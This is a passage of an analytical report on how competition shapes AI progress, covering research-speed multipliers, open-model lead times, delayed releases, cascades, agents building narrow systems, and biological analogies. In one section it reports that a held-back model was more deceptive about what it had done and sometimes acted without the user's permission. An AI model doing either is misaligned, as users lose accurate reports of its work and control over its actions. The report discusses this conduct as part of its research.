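The multiplier is the time an expert takes to reach a given score divided by the time a model takes to reach it, so a model that matches an expert's 40-hour result in 20 hours has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

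The quality of the models' final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period with no sign of acceleration. Recent models reach an expert's result much sooner than earlier models did, but the margin by which they surpass it hasn't grown as quickly.

Research as a whole also speeds up by less than 2.3 times, because the multiplier applies only to experiments. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 spent on experiments and 40 on everything else. The multiplier cuts the experiments to 26 days and the project to 66, so the project runs about 1.5 times as fast. Even if the experiments took no time, the project would still take 40 days.

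Some of that other work is harder to automate. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems, so they did not test whether models can choose problems worth solving. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to judge which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among humans. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of their problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested roughly halved, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

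Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the submissions for new ideas, and it found that every component already appeared in the published literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, so this result doesn't show that the models are less inventive than the experts. It does mean that progress could slow if further gains depend on new ideas.

The feedback from better models to faster research does not always favour breadth, because a company could train a specialist in AI research and neglect everything else. But Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the improvement they measured may be a by-product of general gains, since developers may not yet be training directly for AI research skill. If so, building a better general model has so far been a practical way to get a better AI researcher. Rivals make a company more eager to use this feedback, but it would work without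 them.

### Whether competition speeds up innovation

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition makes companies innovate more. In 2005 Philippe Aghion and colleagues argued that competition increases innovation up to a point and then reduces it, an inverted-U relationship.

Their model has two companies in each industry. Suppose a company one step ahead earns 100 a year while the other earns nothing. Two companies that are level each earn 50 if they avoid undercutting each other, and less the harder they compete.

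| Competition between level companies | Each earns when level | Gain from pulling ahead | Gain from catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Strong | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Very strong | 5 | 95 | 5 |

Stronger competition gives companies that are level with their rivals more reason to innovate, because pulling ahead lets them escape it. It gives laggards less reason, because catching up only gets them a share in a price war. In the basic model, a leader can't get more than one step ahead, so once one company takes the lead, only the laggard innovates.

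The overall effect of competition on innovation depends on how many industries have companies that are level with each other. When competition is weak, most industries are level, because laggards catch up quickly and level companies are slow to pull ahead. A little more competition then speeds up innovation. When competition is very strong, one company soon pulls ahead and laggards seldom try to catch up, so most industries have one leader and one laggard, and more competition slows innovation.

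Aghion and colleagues found this pattern in the patents of British companies from 1973 to 1994. But in 2013 Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers, so the pattern doesn't always hold.

The leading AI companies resemble the level companies in the model. Amodei wrote in November that those in the United States are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Under the model, rivalry should therefore spur them on. Whether it continues to do so depends on how long a leader can profit from its lead before someone offers the same abilities at a much lower price.

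### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models limit that time. For each major open model, Raschka found the first day a public closed model had reached the same score. The best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out in December. Earlier gaps were similar, at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

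Epoch AI, a research group with its own capability index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Such estimates depend heavily on the tests used. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024. But the research firm SemiAnalysis combined four tests and found that no open model matched GPT-4o, released that May, until December. All of these figures leave out private models, so the companies' true lead may be longer.

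A short lead can make research unprofitable. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train. It earns $1 billion a month until an open model matches it, then $100 million a month for the rest of a one-year life. It earns $3.9 billion with a three-month lead, which covers its cost, but only $2.1 billion with a one-month lead, which leaves its developer with a $900 million loss.

The leading companies don't seem to have reached that point yet. Open models have been only a few months behind closed ones since at least 2024, yet closed developers have kept increasing their spending. That spending is weak evidence that their research pays for itself, because Anthropic isn't profitable. Investors are covering its losses, and they could be wrong about future profits. Competition may already be strong enough to make research unprofitable, even though developers are still doing it.

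Price cuts also affect closed and open developers differently. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model was three points behind the leading closed model and cost 60% as much. An open developer can accept low profits if it has other reasons to release a model, such as selling cloud computing, but a company that mainly sells access to closed models can't do so for long.

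### Models that companies held back

Competition doesn't always force companies to release improvements as soon as they can. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than earlier OpenAI models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was also more deceptive about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

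A more capable model lost its place to less capable ones because its developer also judged it on other traits. But the decision didn't change OpenAI's direction. The company said it would work on the safety of future models it expected to be even more capable, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Anthropic then delayed the main training run for its next model from November until January, at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment first. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance the frontier to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might simply be between training runs and refining its existing models.

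Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the six-week delay will make little difference. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead over its rivals, but a delay of that length can still barely change when anyone reaches a given capability.

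Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps it up, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

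These decisions show that companies have some freedom to slow down, but it appears limited. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

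### Planned progress and selection

Rivalry can speed up progress without any selection among AI systems. A company that fears losing customers may train a better model before any leave. Competition produces this gain by changing the company's decisions, so the gain belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation.

DeepMind's founders set out to build general AI in 2010, and OpenAI's did so in 2015, before the present market for chatbots existed, so competition for customers can't have given them that goal. The goal may have helped determine which companies grew, since investors put far more money into developers with general ambitions than into most makers of narrow systems. This is selection among companies, but it was based on investors' forecasts, which can be wrong for years before anyone loses money.

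In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei gives a similar mixture of reasons for not stopping AI development: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. Only the first reason concerns rivalry, and that rivalry is between countries. He also acknowledges that a leading company accelerates the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy leads other companies to race toward superintelligence as well.

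A binding agreement among the main developers to slow down would work only if new developers didn't replace them. That is unlikely to happen for now, because few newcomers could afford to train a frontier model. Open-weight models make it more likely over time, because a newcomer can start from a model only a few months behind the frontier.

### If the money ran short

A fall in funding would slow progress at the frontier before stopping it. Suppose that each year, better chips and methods double the effective computing power a dollar of training buys. If spending also doubles each year, the effective computing power behind the best models grows fourfold a year. If spending stays flat, that computing power still doubles, and it stops growing only if spending halves every year. In practice, the slowdown would probably be worse, because the same investors pay for the research that produces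 better methods.

If expected profits fell, some developers would close or merge, and the survivors might earn more and regain a reason to invest. They could also rent computers cheaply from data centres that had lost customers. But a lone survivor would have less reason to build a new model quickly, and might prefer to make its existing one cheaper to run.

A company that could no longer afford to run its largest model might withdraw it and sell only a smaller one, which could even leave the best model on sale less capable than before.

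Open-weight models limit how far this could go. If every closed developer shut down, anyone with enough hardware could still run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs as well as the best public closed models did at the start of September 2026.

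## General capability in one system or spread across many

Competition could raise the general capability of a population of AI systems while lowering that of its typical member. A hospital can treat almost any illness, even though no one on its staff could treat them all. Similarly, if every company stopped training frontier models, the existing ones could keep running beside millions of small, narrow programs. Together these systems could still do everything that AI does today, although most could do very little alone.

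### The cost of working together

The best-known example of the division of labour is the pin factory in Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* (1776). An untrained man working alone could scarcely make one pin a day, while ten men who divided the steps made about 48,000 a day between them. Smith thought the size of the market limited how far labour could be divided, since a village that buys few pins can't keep ten pin-makers busy.

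Becker and Murphy (1992) argued that other limits usually matter more, especially the cost of coordinating specialists and the amount of general knowledge available. A small model illustrates the effect of coordination. Suppose *n* workers share a job, and each produces

*output per worker = 10√n − c(n − 1)*

where *c* is the cost of coordinating with each colleague. The best team size is *(5/c)²*. If *c* is 1, the job is best split among 25 specialists, and if *c* falls to 0.5, among 100. If *c* is 5 or more, one generalist should do everything.

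For AI agents, *c* includes the tokens one agent uses to explain a job to another, waiting time, and mistakes caused by details lost along the way. Coordination had almost no overhead in the agent economy of Qi and colleagues, which helps explain why specialists did so well in its financial tasks.

### Services, agents and patchworks

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a future of highly divided AI labour that he called comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. One of these tasks is developing new services, so the collection can expand to cover almost any job without any single system being able to do them all. In this scenario, services also speed up AI research by automating more and more of its steps, but no system has to rewrite itself.

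Critics expected integrated agents to outcompete such a collection. The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued against earlier proposals for AI that only advises people in 2016. Branwen claimed that an agent acts faster because it doesn't wait for a human to approve each step, and learns better because it can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on Drexler's report in 2019, also doubted that bounded services would stay competitive with unified agents.

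Gwern's argument has held up well as a forecast, since agents now generate much of the demand for AI models. But it is a stronger argument for autonomy than for breadth. An agent that handles only refunds can act without supervision and still be narrow. The case for breadth has to rest on reducing the need for coordination. A single system that understands both the law and the engineering of a project can combine them without the exchange of information that separate specialist systems would need.

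In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind revived the idea that general capability could be spread across many systems. They suggest that AI as general as a human may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents with complementary skills and tools, none of which is that general by itself. One reason they give is that a frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so buyers settle for something cheaper that is good enough. If they are right, safety tests of individual models could miss the most capable system. They therefore propose rules for the markets in which agents deal with one another.

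The present market only partly fits this. Buyers choose cheaper models, but most of the cheap models visible on OpenRouter are general. A single general model can also play every role in a team, as in the economy of Qi and colleagues, so labour can be divided among agents with the same underlying abilities. A true patchwork requires members that have lost some abilities or never had them.

### Microbes that let their neighbours do the work

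Evolution has spread essential functions across different species without anyone planning it. *Prochlorococcus*, the most abundant photosynthetic microbe in the sea, lacks an important enzyme for breaking down hydrogen peroxide. In sterile seawater, sunlight can produce enough peroxide to kill the microbe within hours. It survives in the ocean because other microbes remove the peroxide. Peroxide passes easily through cell membranes, so cells that break it down to protect themselves also remove it from the water around them.

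*The Black Queen Hypothesis* (Morris, Lenski and Zinser, 2012) explained how this dependence could evolve. The name refers to the queen of spades in the card game Hearts, a card that players try to avoid but someone must hold. The hypothesis applies to functions that use up scarce resources, are essential to the community, and are "leaky", meaning that neighbours share the benefit. Once enough neighbours perform such a function, a cell that stops performing it grows faster.

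For a cell that would die without any help, the loss spreads as long as

*share of the scarce resource saved > 1 − (help received ÷ help needed)*

*Prochlorococcus* needs about 0.2% less iron without the enzyme. Even that small saving could let the descendants of a single mutant make up 99% of the world's *Prochlorococcus* in under 125 years. By this rule, the loss would stop spreading only when neighbours supplied less than 99.8% of the protection needed. If the enzyme took 20% of a cell's iron, the loss would continue until neighbours supplied less than 80%. A function that uses more resources can therefore become scarcer before selection stops favouring its loss.

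The few microbes that keep performing a function may become more general than the rest. A cell that has dropped one function is smaller and needs fewer resources, so dropping another saves a larger share of what it uses. Morris and colleagues suggest that microbes that depend on others therefore simplify faster and faster, while a small minority of helpers keeps many functions. The community can be abundant and productive, but losing a rare helper could be catastrophic for it.

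Even competitors can help. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* suggests that other photosynthetic microbes, and not only the bacteria that researchers first credited, contributed to Prochlorococcus's loss of the enzyme.

Losing an ability doesn't always give a cell an advantage, even when its neighbours can supply what it lacks. In *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities*, researchers watched individual *E. coli* cells that could no longer make an amino acid. These cells grew poorly beside normal ones, which leaked too little of it, and did even worse when they clustered together and used up the local supply. They gained an advantage only when the researchers added amino acids or when leakage passed a threshold.

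An important difference between the Black Queen and an AI market is that a company supplying general capability can charge for it. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* stresses that microbial helpers are passive and earn nothing for their help. An AI supplier that many narrow systems depend on might therefore profit from that dependence instead of becoming rare.

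### Smaller brains in larger societies

Social insects may also need less brain per individual. In *Distributed cognition and social brains*, O'Donnell, Bulova and colleagues (2015) compared 29 species of wasp and found that social species had relatively smaller mushroom bodies, the brain regions that support learning and memory, than solitary species. They suggest that colony members can rely on communication in place of some individual cognition. Among the social species, neither colony size nor the difference between queens and workers was clearly linked to brain investment, so the reduction seems to have come with social life itself rather than with larger or more complex colonies.

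In *The Distributed Brainpower of Social Insects* (Yong, 2015), O'Donnell calls the size of brain regions "a blunt tool" but argues that it still matters, because brain tissue is a heavy burden for a flying insect. The pattern also doesn't hold for all social insects. *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* calls the evidence equivocal, since workers in some ant species with larger colonies have relatively larger brains, and so do some social bees.

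Most workers in these colonies are sterile, so their intelligence spreads only if it helps the colony reproduce. Copies of an AI model are in a similar position when one company runs them all. The company does best with whichever combination of systems earns the most, even if each system is very limited.

Human brains may have shrunk for a related reason, but researchers dispute both the shrinkage and its cause. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (2021), DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues analysed 985 skulls of humans, their ancestors and fossil apes, and estimated that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They think people could manage with smaller brains once they could store knowledge outside their own heads and make decisions in groups.

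In *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) objected that more than half the skulls in DeSilva's sample dated from the last 100 years and only 23 came from the critical period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. When they averaged the skulls from each century, the decrease in brain size disappeared. In *Human brains have shrunk* (2023), DeSilva's team accepted that its sample was skewed, but pointed out that averaging by century gives a single old skull as much weight as hundreds of recent ones. In its revised data, *Homo sapiens* skulls from before the end of the last Ice Age average 1,458 cubic centimetres, compared with about 1,304 for recent people. The reply also lists 19 earlier studies that found a decrease, by 8.5% on average.

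So many studies report that human brains have shrunk since the Ice Age that some shrinkage seems likely. DeSilva and colleagues cite an estimate that smaller bodies account for less than a fifth of it. The date is much less certain, and even a firm date wouldn't show that shared knowledge was the cause. Human brains also shrink slightly in González-Forero and Gómez-Robles's simulation, by about 20 g, but this happens around 180,000 years ago, long before complex societies.

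A computer model offers only weak support for the idea that social interaction can make up for having less brain tissue. In *Shrunken Social Brains?*, Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and colleagues (2021) evolved simulated robots with two or three neurons, alone or in pairs. Two-neuron robots in pairs had about as much variety in their neural activity as three-neuron robots alone. But the robots had no task except to vary their neural activity, and the solitary ones received no input from their surroundings, so the comparison is poor evidence about ability.

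### Borrowing a larger model's abilities

AI systems can use other systems' capabilities in ways that microbes and wasps can't. The simplest is routing, in which a program sends each request to the cheapest model that it predicts will do the job well enough. In a cascade, the cheap model answers first, and the request goes to a larger model only if the cheap model's confidence is low.

Suppose a small model costs one cent per question and gets 800 of 1,000 right, while a large one costs ten cents and gets 920 right. The small model marks 300 of its answers as doubtful, including 150 of its 200 mistakes. The large model then answers those 300 questions and gets 240 right. With the small model's 650 correct answers to the other 700, this cascade gets 890 right for $40. The large model alone would get 30 more right but cost $100.

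Cascades of more than two models seem to add very little. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested cascades built from eight models on five benchmarks, using nine measures of confidence. Depending on the benchmark and the measure, two-model cascades beat the best single model within the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Allowing three, four or five models gave no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points on average.

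A small model may have low confidence in an answer because it is weak, in which case a larger model can help, or because the question is hard for every model, in which case passing it on wastes money. Bouchard tested this with simulated confidence scores. When accurate scores reflected only whether the current model was right, adding a third model improved results on four of the five benchmarks, by 0.4 to 1.1 points. These gains vanished when equally accurate scores also reflected difficulty shared by all the models.

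A single buyer may therefore need only two models at a time, one cheap and one capable, though buyers with different budgets may choose different pairs. The test used questions with right or wrong answers and models mostly from 2024 and 2025, so results could differ for open-ended work or newer models.

Distillation trains a small model on a large one's answers, so it needs the large model only once, while routing and cascades need it every day. Distillation is also the closest thing in AI to a leaky function, because competitors may gain abilities that they didn't pay to develop. A company that sells a model's answers can forbid customers to train rival models on them, but it can't easily enforce the ban.

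### Agents that write their own replacements

A general agent can also build the narrow system itself. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, call this "bottling". They gave ten models three large, repetitive jobs: extracting facts from product listings, judging whether products matched shoppers' searches, and detecting AI-written text. Each job had between 2.6 and 5.6 million items. An agent had ten hours, one graphics chip and a limit of 5 million tokens, far too few for the general model to read every item. The agent could instead write a program, train a small model, or combine the two.

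Using Claude Opus 5 to judge all the search results directly would have cost an estimated $17,273. The narrow systems it built did the job for about $26 and achieved 82% of its score. For the product listings, the cost fell from about $27,900 to $31, and they achieved 95% of its score.

At these prices, judging one search result directly costs about two-thirds of a cent, so building the narrow system is cheaper for more than about 4,000 results, if the buyer can accept the lower quality.

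Most agents did much worse, and 48 of the 60 runs fell clearly short of what the same model achieved when it handled items one at a time. In 31 runs, the agent also did worse than a simple distillation recipe with the same token budget, in which a cheap general model labelled examples and a very small model trained on them. One agent saw only the first 49 items of a file, concluded there were no others, and declared the job finished with almost its whole budget left. Eight runs used up their tokens without delivering the required file.

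Some of the loss came from the token limit rather than a lack of ability. When Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the runs that had hit the limit and let them continue, Opus 5's narrow systems improved enough at detecting AI text to outperform Opus 5 itself. But most of the loss across all runs remained.

Sonthalia and colleagues expect the most capable system for a task to be a large, expensive generalist, which can then build cheap specialists faster than human experts could. In such a market, general systems would survive by building the narrow systems that handle most tasks. But the system that builds the specialists need not be a frontier model. GLM 5.3 Flash closed 39% of the gap between uninformative and perfect answers for less than a dollar per job, while Opus 5 closed 42% for about $29. The distillation recipe, which beat many agents, also used GLM 5.3 Flash, so it too depended on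 a general model, though a cheap one.

The finished systems almost never called the general model again. A cascade needs its large model to keep working properly, but a bottled program can run without one until its task changes.

### A population with stable tasks

Three hypothetical populations show how much the outcome depends on the environment. In the first two, using a general system costs one cent per case, while a narrow program costs $30 to build and a hundredth of a cent per case to run, so building one saves money on any task with more than about 3,000 cases.

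The first population does 1,000 kinds of task, each a million times a year. The tasks seldom change, and routing them costs almost nothing. Using general systems for everything would cost $10 million a year. Suppose instead that narrow programs handle all but the hardest 2% of cases, which they pass to general systems. Building the programs costs $30,000, running them costs $100,000, and using general systems for the hard cases costs $200,000.

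Narrow programs now handle 98% of the work, but general systems are still needed for the hard cases and for building replacement programs. About 70% of the money goes to general systems, including the fees for building the programs, but that income has fallen from $10 million to $230,000. A lone supplier could charge more for the hard cases. Competing suppliers would keep the price low, and they might all earn too little to train a better model. In that case, general capability would persist in a few systems but stop rising.

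If those suppliers failed, customers might hardly notice at first, because only the hard cases would go unanswered. But if 10% of the tasks changed each year and nobody could rebuild the programs for them, only 59% of the programs would still work after five years. That leaves time for someone to restart a stored general model or for people to write new programs.

### A population under attack

The second population screens payments for fraud, and the criminals adapt. If they get past each new filter after it has checked 1,000 payments, building the filter costs more than the $10 it would cost to have a general system check those payments. If a filter lasts for 100,000 payments, it costs $40 in total, compared with $1,000 for the general system. Narrow filters can therefore persist even when opponents adapt, as long as each filter checks enough cases before it stops working.

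Cascades are less reliable here. A criminal only has to design a payment that the cheap filter approves with high confidence, and it will never reach the general system. Defenders would therefore have to send more cases straight to general systems, including some that look harmless. As in Levins's analysis, conditions that change for everyone at once favour breadth. Cheap, narrow attack programs can also persist, because a criminal who sends thousands of them needs only a few to succeed.

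This population has the best chance of raising general capability, because each side gains by handling tricks the other hasn't seen before. But a simple barrier can end the contest. If every large payment needed a physical key, for example, greater capability wouldn't help a program that lacked the key.

General systems are essential until someone finds such a barrier. Their failure would do damage within days, because the old filters would stay in place while the attacks changed. Several suppliers would help only if their models had different weaknesses. Filters distilled from the same model may share its weaknesses, so an attack that defeats one could defeat them all.

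### Self-sustaining agents short of computing power

The agents in the third population have to obtain their own computing power from a fixed supply. Each needs 100 units a day, including 20 for a general ability to diagnose and repair unfamiliar faults. A version without this ability would need only 80 units, so the same supply could run 25% more copies of it.

Suppose agents can benefit from each other's repairs, perhaps because those that solve a problem leave the solution where others can copy it. The Black Queen rule then applies directly if an agent's growth falls in proportion to the repairs it misses. Dropping the ability to repair saves 20% of an agent's computing power, so agents keep losing it until the remaining repairers meet only about 80% of the demand. If each repairer can serve 20 other agents, repairers end up as about 4% of the population. If they can keep their solutions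 private and trade them for computing power, they can support themselves through repair, and more agents keep the ability.

The few repairers are necessary, and losing them would do much more harm than it would in a market that people run. If unrepaired faults disabled 5% of the other agents each week, half would be gone in about 14 weeks. Some of the survivors might have access to the weights of an old general model but lack the computing power to run it. The failures would free some of that power, so a survivor that knew how to start the general model could bring it back.

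This population needs repairers only because its agents are too complicated to discard. Programs as simple as those in Tierra can replace a broken copy instead of repairing it. If such programs displaced the agents, general capability could disappear while the population kept growing.
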